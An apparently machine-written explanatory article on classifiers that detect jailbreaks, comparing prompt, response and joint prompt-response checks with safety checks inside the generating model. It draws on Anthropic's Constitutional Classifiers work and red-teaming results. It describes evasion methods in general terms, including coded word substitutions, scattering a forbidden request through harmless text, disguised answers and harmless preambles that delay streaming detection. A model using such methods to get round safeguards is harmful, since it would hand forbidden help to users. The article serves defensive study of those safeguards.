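# Separate classifiers for detecting jailbreaks from prompt and response, compared with safety checks inside the generating model

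## What is a jailbreak classifier, and where can it sit in a chat system?

A jailbreak classifier is a model that reads part or all of an exchange between a user and a chatbot and estimates how likely it is that the chatbot is giving help its developer has forbidden. If the estimate is high enough, the system withholds the answer. Most classifiers are language models, usually smaller than the one they protect, but a few are very small functions that take the chatbot's internal computations as input.

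The generating model is the language model that writes the chatbot's answers. Its developer gives it safety training, a further round of training that teaches it to refuse requests for things like weapons instructions or malware. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to produce the forbidden content anyway. *JailbreakEval* (Ran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines success using a judge O, which takes the forbidden question x and the response y. O(x, y) is 1 if the response fulfils the question's forbidden intent in a harmful way, and 0 otherwise. The attack success rate is the share of forbidden questions for which O(x, y) is 1. The judge needs the question as well as the response because a violent rant that never answers the question is not a successful jailbreak, while laboratory instructions without any alarming words may be.

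*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, concentrates on the universal jailbreak, a single prompting strategy that draws out detailed, specific answers to the vast majority of forbidden questions in a domain. It argues that a jailbreak that works only now and then is of little use to someone with no training in chemistry, who needs help at many steps and cannot check whether an answer is right. A universal jailbreak is much more worrying because it in effect gives that person a model with no safeguards.

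A classifier normally outputs a score that can be read loosely as a probability of harm, and the operator blocks whatever scores above a chosen threshold. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) describes both commercial moderation services and smaller text classifiers this way. Raising the threshold blocks fewer harmless exchanges (false positives) but lets more harmful ones through (false negatives). Sharma and colleagues tuned their first prototype for robustness, and it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. A later version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on 5,000 sampled conversations, partly because of new thresholds and partly because of better training data. To set those thresholds, the team tried many combinations and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives.

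Nobody has labelled live traffic as harmful or harmless, so operators tend to report the flag rate, which is the share of all traffic that the classifier blocks. When attacks are rare, nearly all blocked exchanges are harmless, and the flag rate roughly approximates the false-positive rate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a flag rate of 0.05% over a month of Claude traffic, or about 500 exchanges per million.

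### One exchange, step by step

If a user buries a request for forbidden instructions in a long piece of fiction, a prompt classifier can score the prompt before the generating model writes anything. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of jailbreak defences, lists the saved computation as an advantage of checking this early. It also notes that a prompt classifier has little evidence to use when the harmful purpose is hidden in harmless-looking text. The classifier has to infer from the request what the answer would contain.

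If the prompt passes, the generating model processes it. Each layer of the model's network turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a long list of numbers, called internal activations, which a check can also use. A probe is a very small classifier that reads activations instead of text. *PGuard* (2026), a design of this general kind, computes a risk score at every token, both in the prompt and in the response as the model writes it, without changing the model. Reading activations requires control of the model's weights, the learned numbers that define it, so a company that rents a closed model through an online interface cannot use this kind of check.

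The model then generates its response one token at a time. A response classifier can wait until the text is complete, but *Kelp* (2025) argues that this adds delay and that the user may see unsafe content before the system can block it. A streaming classifier instead checks the text as it is generated. The one built by Sharma and colleagues produces a new score at every token, predicting whether the *complete* response will be harmful, and the system stops the response as soon as a score crosses the threshold. This works only if the cut-off is implemented correctly. In their testing programme, the team traced one apparent universal jailbreak to an implementation error that let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the classifier had flagged the response.

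The remaining option is to check the prompt and the response together. The sentence "warm the second one gently, then add the first" could be part of a recipe for a sauce or a poison, and nobody could tell which from the sentence alone. A pair classifier scores the response in the context of the prompt, so it at least has the information it needs to decide. Cunningham and colleagues built a version they call an exchange classifier, which first scores the prompt by itself. As the generating model writes, the classifier then scores the new tokens in batches, each in the context of the full conversation.

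Operators can combine these checks by running two classifiers side by side or in a cascade, where a classifier that needs little compute screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to one that needs more. Wang and colleagues define a jailbreak of a guarded system as successful only if the guard allows the exchange and the generating model still produces the harmful content. An added layer therefore helps to the extent that it fails on different prompts from the existing layers. If a classifier misses the same prompts that the generating model fails to refuse, it uses extra compute without blocking any more jailbreaks.

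### Checks that stay inside the generating model

Detecting jailbreaks does not require a second model. *SELF-GUARD* (Wang, Yang and colleagues) divides defences into safety training and "safeguards", meaning additional models that filter the output, but several arrangements fall between the two.

The simplest safety check inside the generating model is trained refusal, where the same weights produce both the safety judgement and the answer in a single pass. This adds no computation at run time. However, according to Krishna, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, it entangles safety behaviour and general ability in one set of parameters. A developer who discovers a new threat has to retrain and redeploy the whole model, and the safety training often lowers performance on tasks unrelated to safety.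 The generating model could also be trained to act as an explicit classifier. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, decide against this for much the same reasons, since it would have side effects on performance, leave less freedom to patch, and further complicate the training process.

A model can also check its own response in a second call to the same weights. In *LLM Self Defense*, Phute, Helbling and colleagues (2023) show the finished response to a fresh instance of the model, without the user's prompt, and use a fixed question to ask whether the text is harmful. GPT-3.5 caught 98% of its own harmful responses this way with no false alarms. Llama 2 caught the same share, but it also flagged 9% of harmless responses, and 42% when the question came before the text instead of after it. The test used only 50 harmful and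 50 harmless responses from each model, and the attacks behind the harmful ones were not designed to mislead the check. Krishna and colleagues instead put the judging question at the end of the existing conversation. This takes less compute because the system can reuse earlier computation, but the jailbreak is still in the context when the model judges.

A small adapter on shared weights is one step closer to a separate classifier. The usual kind is the low-rank adapter, or LoRA. The developer freezes the original weights and trains a few small matrices that modify their effect. These matrices typically have less than 1% as many parameters as the base model, according to *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS* (2026). *LoRA-Guard* (Elesedy, Esperanca and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to moderation on phones. It has separate paths for generation and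 moderation and uses the adapter only for moderation, so ordinary generation is unchanged. It adds 100 to 1,000 times fewer parameters than earlier guard models.

That figure is for memory use, and an adapter does not necessarily save time. A low-rank adapter changes the activations at every layer it touches, so the system cannot reuse what the generating model has already computed. Krishna and colleagues note that a 7-billion-parameter model with such an adapter has to process the whole exchange again. They avoid this with a small side network that takes the generating model's unmodified activations as input. Cunningham and colleagues get a similar saving by branching off near the end of the network and retraining only the last layer or layers for classification.

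### What "separate" can mean

The word "separate" covers at least three properties in this literature, and an arrangement can have one without the others.

- **Separate weights.** The checker has its own parameters, so its developer can replace it without touching the generating model.
- **Separate context.** The checker starts from an input that the developer has framed, outside the conversation that the attacker has been shaping.
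- **Separate training objective.** Training rewards the checker for telling harmful from harmless text, with no competing reward for being helpful to the user.

| Arrangement | Separate weights | Separate context | Separate training objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | No | No | No |
| Generating model asked to judge within the same conversation | No | No | No |
| Second call to the same weights in a fresh context | No | Yes | No |
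| Low-rank adapter that re-reads the exchange | Adapter only | Possible | Yes |
| Probe, side network or late branch using the model's activations | Added part only | No | Yes |
| A different general-purpose model, prompted to judge | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dedicated prompt, response or pair classifier | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some of these entries are matters of degree. The classifiers in Anthropic's first big test were fine-tuned copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself. They had their own weights, but because those weights came from the same model, they probably shared some of its blind spots. Separation of context is also a matter of degree. A pair classifier has to read the attacker's prompt, and only a template separates the two by presenting the prompt as material to label. The fresh call in *LLM Self Defense* leaves the prompt out, which isolates it better from the attacker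 but also removes context that only the prompt could provide.

Krishna and colleagues compare a fine-tuned guard model with the base model asked to judge its own response. The two differ in both weights and training, so a gap in their results does not by itself show that using a second set of weights helped.

### Red teaming and rubric grading

Most of the strong claims about these systems rest on red teaming, in which a developer tests a safeguard by paying people, or asking volunteers, to break it. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes, and estimate that 183 actively took part. Participants tried to find one strategy that would extract answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many of the ten questions it answered.

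The team used rubric grading to decide what counted as an answer. They put each forbidden question to a "helpful-only" model, one without safety training, and had a language model list the details that its answers usually contained. A grading model then counted how many of these details appeared in the red teamer's result. A response counted as a success if it reached at least half the score of an average helpful-only answer. None of the 113 reports met this threshold on all ten questions. This finding applies only to the programme in the paper, since Anthropic's later summary, *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, mentions one universal jailbreak from a bug bounty against that first generation of classifiers.

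*Constitutional Classifiers++* keeps the half-score rule but uses eight questions instead of ten. It defines a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that reaches at least half the unguarded score on more than five of the eight. It then divides the number of these vulnerabilities by the number of queries red teamers submitted. This discovery rate allows comparison between systems that received different amounts of attack.

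Sharma and colleagues found that the highest-scoring reports mostly exploited weaknesses in the grader. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others elicited very long answers that matched rubric items simply because they included so much. The rubric also didn't reliably distinguish textbook knowledge from usable instructions.

Attack success rates also depend heavily on the choice of attacks. On a sample of the red teamers' prompts, even the helpful-only model gave a qualifying answer only about 16% of the time, probably because so many prompts had drifted from the original question. Safety training lowered that to 14%, a prompt classifier to 2%, and prompt and response classifiers together to 0.5%. In a separate automated test from the same paper, attacks succeeded 86% of the time against a safety-trained model and below 5% of the time with classifiers.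 That test used only prompts that had already worked on a helpful-only model, and it counted an answer as a success if it covered a quarter of the expected topics, with at least two distinct harmful ones. Both sets of figures favour adding classifiers, but the 14% and 86% figures measure trained refusal under different conditions, so averaging them would be misleading.

Standards for judging whether an attack succeeded vary even more across the wider field. In a review of about 90 papers, Ran and colleagues found human annotation, prompted chat models, trained text classifiers, and simple searches for phrases like "I'm sorry", where an attack counts as successful if no such phrase appears.

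### From moderation endpoints to layered classifiers

The chronology in the survey by Wang and colleagues starts in 2022 with Google's Perspective API and OpenAI's moderation endpoint, which score text for toxicity or for categories such as hate and self-harm. Because they score the language without considering what the user was trying to obtain, they can miss a successful jailbreak in neutral prose. Also in 2022, Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman proposed having a second language model vet each prompt. *LLM Self Defense* followed in August 2023, and in December Meta released Llama Guard, a 7-billion-parameter model that classifies both prompts and responses. Its open successors include WildGuard (2024), which also detects refusals, and Llama Guard 4, which *ReasoningShield* (2025) describes as a 12-billion-parameter classifier that handles images as well as text. Anthropic's *Constitutional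 Classifiers* (January 2025) paired a prompt classifier with a streaming response classifier, which increased computation by 23.7%. Its 2026 successor screens every exchange with a probe and sends the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a fine-tuned model that evaluates prompt and response together. Anthropic reports that this system adds about 1% to computation.

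## What does a classifier gain by reading the prompt and the response together?

Suppose an operator forbids its chatbot from explaining how to make a baking-soda volcano. A user writes that "flour" now means vinegar and "sugar" now means baking soda, then asks for instructions. The chatbot replies, "Put three spoons of sugar in the bottle, pour in the flour and step back."

A response classifier reads only the reply, which looks like strange but innocent kitchen advice. A prompt classifier reads the substitutions and the request and may give them a high score, but the prompt doesn't show whether the chatbot will comply, refuse or misunderstand. A pair classifier reads the substitutions together with the reply, which is enough to detect that the chatbot has given the forbidden instructions.

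Two separate classifiers can also handle this case, as long as the prompt classifier recognises the substitutions as a code. Anthropic's first system relied on this, and Sharma and colleagues trained its prompt classifier to block prompts that try to set up coded communication or that disguise the response so that nobody could understand it without the prompt. But the two classifiers don't share information, so if an attacker hides the key well enough to get past the prompt classifier, the response classifier cannot recover it.

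### Why more text helps an ideal classifier and can hurt a trained one

At any given false-positive rate, the best possible classifier that reads both the prompt and the response catches at least as many harmful exchanges as the best possible classifier that reads only one of them. This is because a classifier with both texts can apply any rule that uses only one and ignore the other text.

A classifier that reads the prompt and response together can catch more than two separate classifiers when the harm depends on how the two combine. Suppose half of all prompts make "flour" and "sugar" stand for the volcano ingredients, and the other half make "butter" and "milk" stand for them. Half of the responses explain how to mix flour and sugar, half how to mix butter and milk, and all four combinations are equally common. An exchange is forbidden only when the response uses the words that the prompt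 redefined; otherwise it is about food. Each prompt and each response is then part of a forbidden exchange exactly half the time, so a classifier that sees only one of them can do no better than output 0.5 for everything. Combining the two scores doesn't help, because both are always 0.5. A classifier that reads both texts can get every case right by checking whether the response uses the redefined words.

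*Constitutional Classifiers++* points out that many disguises, such as standard text encodings, are readable without the prompt. A good response classifier can handle those on its own. Reading the prompt and response together has a theoretical advantage only for exchanges whose meaning depends on both texts, and how common those are among real attacks has to be measured.

The guarantee also doesn't cover classifiers trained on limited data, which learn whatever happens to separate the labels. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) describes how developers often build training sets by collecting harmless responses from safety-trained models, which tend to refuse harmful prompts, and harmful responses from models without that training. In one such dataset, WildGuardMix, no response is labeled both "refusal" and "harmful". In another, GR-Train, only 0.26% of the examples with harmful prompts have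 both labels. A classifier trained on such data can learn that refusal wording means a response is safe, even though a response can begin with an apology and then supply the forbidden content. A prompt classifier can't make this mistake, because it never reads the response.

Harmless text in the prompt can also change a classifier's verdict. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) studied chatbots that look up documents and paste them into the prompt. The study added five Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful queries and collected about 54,000 responses from eight models. Five guard models then judged each response twice, once with the query alone and once with the query plus its passages. The verdict should not have changed, because the response was the same both times and the passages were benign, but it flipped in 8.4% of cases on average and in about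 15% for the worst guard model.

The researchers labelled 150 of these flips by hand and found that 64% replaced a correct verdict with a wrong one. If that sample is typical, the passages spoiled about 5.4% of verdicts and corrected about 3.0%, a net loss of about 2.4 percentage points. The loss is modest, but it occurred without any attacker trying to cause it. Length doesn't seem to be the main reason, since a single passage produced most of the effect and further ones added little. For four of the five guard models, relevant passages caused somewhat more flips than randomly chosen ones, which She and colleagues attribute to relevant passages drawing attention away from the query and response. Asking the guards to reason for longer, or warning them about the added context, helped only slightly.

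Prompt classifiers have the same problem, and in this experiment it was slightly worse. With the response left out, the passages flipped 10.9% of verdicts, 72% of them for the worse. The study therefore doesn't support going back to classifying the prompt alone. It does suggest that a pair classifier is unstable in the same way as a prompt classifier, and that a response classifier that never reads the prompt would avoid this source of instability.

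An attacker can deliberately write a prompt that misleads the classifier. *AutoDefense* (2024) uses a group of language-model agents to filter responses, mainly because a malicious user controls the prompt but has no direct access to the response, so the filter doesn't have to handle every kind of adversarial prompt. A prompt can still tell the generating model what to write, but the words in the response have to come from that model, whereas an attacker can put any words in front of a pair classifier through the prompt.

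In *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) tried to recover the context without reading the attacker's words. They ask a language model to infer a prompt that could have led to the response, and give that prompt to the generating model. If the model refuses it, the system refuses the original prompt too. This can help with a prompt that conceals its intent, but it wouldn't help with the volcano example, because a model working backwards from "pour in the flour" would probably infer a question about baking.

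### Judging the exchange to avoid needless refusals

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) argues for reading the prompt and response together because moderation systems that score them separately for toxicity reject many alarming questions, even when the model would have answered them well. If someone asks how to steal from a shop without getting caught, for example, the model might reply that theft is illegal and has serious consequences, and nothing in that exchange needs blocking.

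BeaverTails proposed "QA moderation", which treats the question and the answer as one item. Annotators checked each pair against 14 categories of harm and marked it safe only if it was "risk-neutral" in all of them, meaning that the pair as a whole neither encouraged harm nor led to it. A pair with a risky question could therefore be safe if the answer removed the risk. QA moderation also lets the system discard a harmful answer and sample another instead of refusing the request.

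The larger version of the dataset has 333,963 annotations covering 99,734 distinct pairs, with answers from Alpaca-7B, a small open model. Crowdworkers agreed on the safe-or-unsafe label about 82% of the time, so even people who read both texts often disagree about what counts as harmful. Ji and colleagues trained a classifier on this kind of data and ran it on the answers of four chat models to 140 provocative prompts. Its labels broadly matched those of human annotators, though a prompted GPT-4 matched them better. The work aimed to reject fewer users and used Alpaca's answers to ordinary provocative questions, and it did not test coded answers.

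Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) provide much better evidence on that original point in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*. They gave 6,000 prompts to seven open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and had a language model judge whether each response complied with a malicious intent. Two human annotators checked 1,050 of the 41,944 resulting prompt-response pairs. One agreed with the judge on 95% of them and the other on 93%.

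The prompt poorly predicted whether the response would be harmful. About 53% of the prompts had a "malicious" label in the dataset they came from, but only 509 of the 6,000 got a harmful response from any of the seven models, and only 18 got one from all seven. The prompt's label matched the verdict on the prompt and response together in 50.46% of pairs. A prompt classifier that has to work for any model must therefore block many prompts that most models would handle safely.

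That 50% figure somewhat overstates the gap. About five in six of the "malicious" prompts came from collections of prompt injections, which try to override a model's instructions but don't necessarily ask for anything harmful. Part of the disagreement therefore comes from using two definitions of malicious, as Mishra and colleagues acknowledge. The variation between models is harder to explain this way, because the models responded to the same prompts and their responses were judged by the same definition.

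They then fine-tuned five classifiers on prompts with their responses and tested each on 6,998 new pairs, once with the response and once without it. The main measure is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises the share of flagged exchanges that are harmful as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random scores would give about 0.036 because 3.56% of the test pairs are harmful. The precision columns give, for one chosen threshold, the share of flagged exchanges that are harmful.

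| Fine-tuned classifier | AUPRC, prompt only | AUPRC, prompt and response | Precision, prompt only | Precision, prompt and response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.444 | 0.683 | 0.465 | 0.644 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | 0.459 | 0.646 | 0.459 | 0.613 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.052 | 0.885 | 0.071 | 0.749 |
| WildGuard | 0.379 | 0.685 | 0.490 | 0.576 |
| LAYA | 0.510 | 0.706 | 0.478 | 0.603 |

All five classifiers improve when they read the response along with the prompt, and recall (the share of harmful exchanges that the classifier flags) rises as well. Llama Guard's large improvement is the least informative of the five. The other four classifiers show that the prompts contain a fair amount of useful information, so Llama Guard's near-chance score on prompts alone probably means that it works poorly without a response because it was trained with one. Every classifier was trained on pairs, so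 the "prompt only" columns don't show how well a good prompt classifier would perform. A classifier trained on prompts from the start might close part of the gap.

Before fine-tuning, adding the response helped only the classifiers designed to use it. WildGuard's AUPRC rose from 0.041 to 0.615, and Llama Guard's from 0.037 to 0.252. For the DeBERTa-v3 prompt-injection detector, AUPRC hardly changed and recall fell from 0.74 to 0.61.

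With only the first 30% of the response, the fine-tuned classifiers reached about 85–95% of the AUPRC they achieved with the whole response. A classifier that reads the prompt and the response during generation could therefore stop many harmful responses well before the end. An attacker who knew this could make the response begin with a harmless preamble.

Diffusion language models provide similar evidence. They start from a masked response and fill it in over several steps instead of writing from left to right. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) trains simple linear classifiers on the model's internal activations, some from the prompt and some from the unfinished response. On two sets of attacks, the prompt classifiers make most of the detections. On DIJA, an attack that weakens prompt-side detection by mixing text with mask tokens, the response classifiers catch many of the cases that the prompt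 classifiers miss. They catch a smaller number on a fourth set, ReNeLLM. Combining the two is worthwhile because they fail on different prompts, although these classifiers read activations rather than finished text.

These studies strongly support adding the response to the prompt, but they provide much less evidence about adding the prompt to the response, which is the comparison the volcano example depends on. Mishra and colleagues did not test a classifier that read only the response, so their table can't show how much of the joint score the response alone would have achieved.

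### Anthropic's comparison of separate and joint reading

Anthropic's researchers adopted joint reading after further testing of their separate prompt and response classifiers revealed two kinds of attack. Some attacks split a forbidden request into pieces and scattered them through harmless-looking material for the generating model to reassemble. Others had the model disguise its answer, sometimes so thoroughly that it could be understood only alongside the prompt. An attacker could combine the two and get past both classifiers in one exchange, though this made the answer somewhat worse.

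Cunningham and colleagues expected a classifier that reads the prompt and response together to help in two ways. First, once the model starts to reassemble a scattered request, its output often resembles the ciphers that the prompt classifier has already learned to block. Second, a substitution that looks innocent in the response is easier to recognise next to the prompt that introduced it.

To test this, they ran red-teaming programmes against two systems. One had separate prompt and response classifiers. The other used a single pair classifier, which was the existing prompt classifier reading the response as well, with no special training on pairs. They set the thresholds so that each system would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Otherwise, one system could have looked more robust just because it blocked more of everything.

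| | Separate prompt and response classifiers | One pair classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Guarded model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 |
| Base of the classifiers | Claude Haiku 3.5 for prompts, a smaller internal model for responses | Claude Haiku 3.5 |
| Red-teaming queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.0089 |
| Attacks that answered all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
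| Reported time to find those attacks | 27 hours on average | 100 hours |
| Relative computing cost | 100 | 150 |
| Refusals in first week of production | 0.073% | 0.038% |

The pair classifier was a little over twice as hard to break, measured by the number of high-risk vulnerabilities (attacks that succeed on more than five of the eight questions) per query. It used about 50% more compute, mainly because a Haiku-sized model now had to process every response. Reading the prompt alongside the response adds little compute, since the system can store and reuse its earlier computation.

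Fifteen vulnerabilities are not many to base a comparison on. The paper reports no significance test, but its published counts are enough to calculate a simple one here. The pair classifier received 226,000 of the 921,000 queries, so if the two systems were equally hard to break per query, each vulnerability would have had a 24.5% chance of turning up there. A result at least this favourable to the pair classifier, with two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities, would then occur by chance about one time in four (0.015 + 0.071 + 0.163 ≈ 0.25). The exact 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from roughly 0.5 to 19, which is consistent with the pair classifier being anywhere from twice as easy to break to many times harder. With 13 vulnerabilities in the other system, the probability would have fallen below 5% only if the pair classifier had none.

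Even this is probably generous, because the test treats every query as an independent attempt, while red teamers build on their earlier successes and may report several versions of one idea. The query totals also depend partly on the classifiers, because the team counted only queries from users whose refusal rate was above 5%, to exclude people who were not really red teaming.

The difference nearly disappears for the attacks that matter most, those that answered all eight questions. Four in 695,000 queries is a rate of 0.0058 per thousand, and one in 226,000 is 0.0044. The difference in discovery times looks larger, but it compares an average of four self-reported times with a single one. The pair classifier's other vulnerability must also have taken less than 30 hours to find, because the paper reports that the longest time to a first vulnerability in any system tested was 30 hours, for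 a later system.

That later work adds some support. A two-stage cascade of pair classifiers had five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, almost exactly the same rate as the single pair classifier. Pooling the two gives seven in 795,000, and the same calculation against the separate classifiers gives a probability of about 0.08. But the cascade also used newer base models, and its red teamers worked under a revised bounty with four of the eight questions replaced, so the pooled figure reflects those changes too.

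The lower refusal rate in production is arguably better evidence for reading the prompt and response together. Both systems were set to the same strictness on WildChat, but the pair classifier refused about half as much of Anthropic's production traffic as the other system. The two figures may come from different weeks and different mixes of users, so some of the gap could have other causes. Still, a lower refusal rate is the benefit Ji and colleagues had predicted, and there is far more production traffic than there are successful jailbreaks.

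The classifiers being compared also guarded different models. Cunningham and colleagues reply that this should not substantially affect the comparison, because the earlier Anthropic study found that a system's robustness depends mostly on its classifiers. That seems right for refusals. In the earlier study, safety training made little difference on the red teamers' prompts, and the classifiers provided most of the protection. But the reply doesn't address differences in ability. A more capable model may be better at following a request with a complicated disguise, which would make Opus 4 harder to guard and the pair classifier's result more impressive than it looks. It could also be better at recognizing the real request behind the disguise and refusing it.

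Classifier size is a bigger problem for Anthropic's comparison. The separate system checked responses with a model smaller than Haiku 3.5, while the pair system used Haiku 3.5 itself. Sharma and colleagues had trained classifiers of five sizes on the same data and found that larger ones caught more jailbreaks at the same false-positive rate. A Haiku-sized response classifier might therefore have beaten the smaller one without reading the prompt. Two attacks that Cunningham and colleagues examined hint at this. Both combined a scattered request with a disguised answer, and neither disguise depended on the prompt, so a stronger response classifier could in principle have understood both answers on their own. Separating the effect of context from the effect of size would require guarding the same model with two classifiers of equal size, one reading only the response and the other reading the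 prompt as well. Anthropic's comparison did not include this test.

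## How is a classifier trained on prompt and response pairs?

Anthropic's pair classifier began as a prompt classifier. Cunningham and colleagues made its training data by having language models write examples from a list of rules, a method that Sharma and colleagues published in January 2025.

### From written rules to training examples

Sharma and colleagues call the list of rules a constitution. It describes in ordinary language what the classifier should block and allow. In the version for chemical weapons, the harmful part covers acquiring, producing and delivering the most tightly controlled chemicals, and evading the controls on buying them. The harmless part covers subjects like school chemistry, common medicines and fermentation. The harmless part also lists phishing scams and counterfeit money, because this classifier is only meant to detect content about chemical weapons and some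 other safeguard has to deal with those.

Adding examples generated from the harmless part improved robustness by over 40%, even though the training set already included a pool of harmless text. This is probably because a classifier that has seen little harmless chemistry gives ordinary chemistry questions high scores, so the operator has to set a higher threshold to avoid blocking them, which lets more attacks through.

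Once the rules were written, the team used a helpful-only model (one without safety training) to write prompts for every category, then both harmful and harmless responses to each prompt. Even this model sometimes refused, so another language model filtered out the refusals. This should avoid the refusal shortcut found in datasets like WildGuardMix, since one model wrote both kinds of response and neither kind contains many refusals.

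The next step, augmentation, makes altered copies of these examples with the same meaning and label. The team translated the examples into other languages, paraphrased them with a language model, varied the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the chatbot), applied known jailbreak techniques, and combined several of these changes. More kinds of alteration generally made the classifier more robust.

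The team also tried automated red teaming, in which a language model reads descriptions of known jailbreaks and writes new ones. The model outlines a conversation and then fills in each stage, which produces longer attacks than a single request would. Many of the attacks that seemed to succeed had drifted away from the forbidden question, and training on them made the classifier worse. The team kept only attacks whose responses overlapped enough with a helpful-only model's answer to the question without a jailbreak. To balance these attacks, the team added about as many harmless questions on the same alarming topics, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons. The attacks and harmless questions together made up less than 2% of the training data.

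Automated red teaming is an optional part of the training. It helped the prototype that the human red teamers tested, but the team left it out of the later system that produced their best-known test result, because the "harmless" questions came too close to the forbidden categories and made the labels noisy.

The last part of the training data is a large pool of ordinary harmless prompts and responses, which Anthropic collected from contractors rather than from its users' conversations.

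The team then fine-tuned a language model on this data. The best starting point was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that had only been through pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. Starting from the finished chatbot gave worse classifiers. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a chatbot has already learned a broad notion of harm, such as treating any talk of explosives as dangerous, which conflicts with the narrower definition in the constitution. A version further trained to be helpful whatever the consequences was also a worse starting point than the pretrained one, so excessive caution may not be the whole explanation. This is modest evidence for giving the classifier its own weights, since the training that makes a good chatbot seems to make a precise rule harder to learn.

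### Scoring a response token by token

The prompt classifier uses a template that presents the conversation, explains what counts as harmful, and ends with an unfinished sentence that the model can complete with either "harmful" or "not harmful". The classifier's score is the probability of "harmful".

The response classifier has to produce a new score at every token, so it uses a value head instead. This is a small linear layer that turns the model's activations at a token into a single number z, which the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts to a score between 0 and 1. In the team's tests, the template method was more accurate for both prompts and responses, though the difference was smaller for responses. They chose the value head for responses because it made streaming simpler.

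Training minimises this loss for a response of T tokens:

L = λ · L_NTP + Σ BCE(y, p_t), summed over t = 1, …, T

Here y is 1 if the whole response is harmful and 0 if it is harmless, and p_t is the score after t tokens. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is −ln(p_t) for a harmful response and −ln(1 − p_t) for a harmless one, so the loss is much larger for a confident mistake than for an uncertain one. L_NTP is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, and λ sets its weight. It acts as a regulariser, limiting how closely the model can fit the training labels at the expense of its existing ability to predict text.

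The label describes the whole response, but the loss applies it from the first token, even if nothing harmful has appeared yet. The classifier therefore has to predict whether the response will become harmful. Suppose two responses begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to give forbidden instructions. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this kind of loss pushes the score towards 0.5 throughout the shared paragraph.

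There is also a choice about what p_t should be. It could be the current score, or it could be the running maximum, the highest score so far. Here is an example with invented scores and a threshold of 0.70:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current score | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Running maximum | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The system stops the response at the third token, so the user never sees the later tokens and their lower scores make no difference. If the response was harmful, stopping it was correct, but the current scores still give a total cross-entropy of 8.33, partly because of the lower scores on the last two tokens. The running maximum gives 5.97. If the response was harmless, stopping it was a mistake, but the current scores give a loss of only 2.35, compared with 4.98 for the running maximum. The running maximum therefore matches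 the consequences better, and Sharma and colleagues found that it improved performance.

Its drawback is that the third, fourth and fifth positions all depend on the score at the third token. Training adjusts that one score three times over and learns nothing from the fourth and fifth, which can make it unstable. The team's solution was to blend the two:

p_t = (1 − ω) · current score + ω · running maximum

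The weight ω rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. When ω is 0.5, the fifth token in the example counts as 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.50.

A streaming classifier can flag a harmful response too late. To measure this, Sharma and colleagues took the responses to about 10,000 jailbreak attempts and cut off each flagged response at the token where the response classifier's score crossed the threshold. A language model judged that the text up to that point was already harmful in 117 cases, or 1.17% of all attempts.

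### From prompt classifier to pair classifier

To build the 2026 pair classifier, Cunningham and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Haiku 3.5 on the same kind of synthetic data, using a constitution that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They then ran this prompt classifier on the prompt and response together.

The template that Sharma and colleagues published for their prompt classifier may explain why this worked. It instructs the classifier to check whether any turn, by the user or the assistant, requests or contains forbidden information, and it explicitly includes unfinished responses. In a long conversation, the "prompt" already contains the assistant's earlier replies, so the classifier had probably read plenty of assistant text during training. If the later classifier kept a similar template, it could treat the new response as another turn to check.

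The system has to append a question to the conversation each time it needs a verdict of this kind. This may be why the pair classifier scores a response in batches of tokens instead of one token at a time. Cunningham and colleagues show that a pair classifier can work without special training on pairs, but they don't say how much that training would have added, so it might still help.

### What open classifiers read and learn from

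Sharma and colleagues left out some details of their method for security reasons. Open classifiers are easier to examine because anyone can download and test them.

Meta did not release the training data for the original *Llama Guard* model (2023). *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) introduced an open alternative because existing open classifiers did badly on jailbreaks and couldn't identify refusals. A harm label can't separate a refusal from a harmless answer. If someone asks how to kill a Python process (a running program), for example, the correct answer and a needless refusal are both harmless.

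| Classifier | What it reads | Training | What it outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (2023) | Prompts and responses | Fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on unreleased data | Safe or unsafe |
| WildGuard (2024) | The prompt with its response | Fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 48,783 prompts and 37,976 prompt-response pairs | Separate labels for prompt harm, response harm and refusal |
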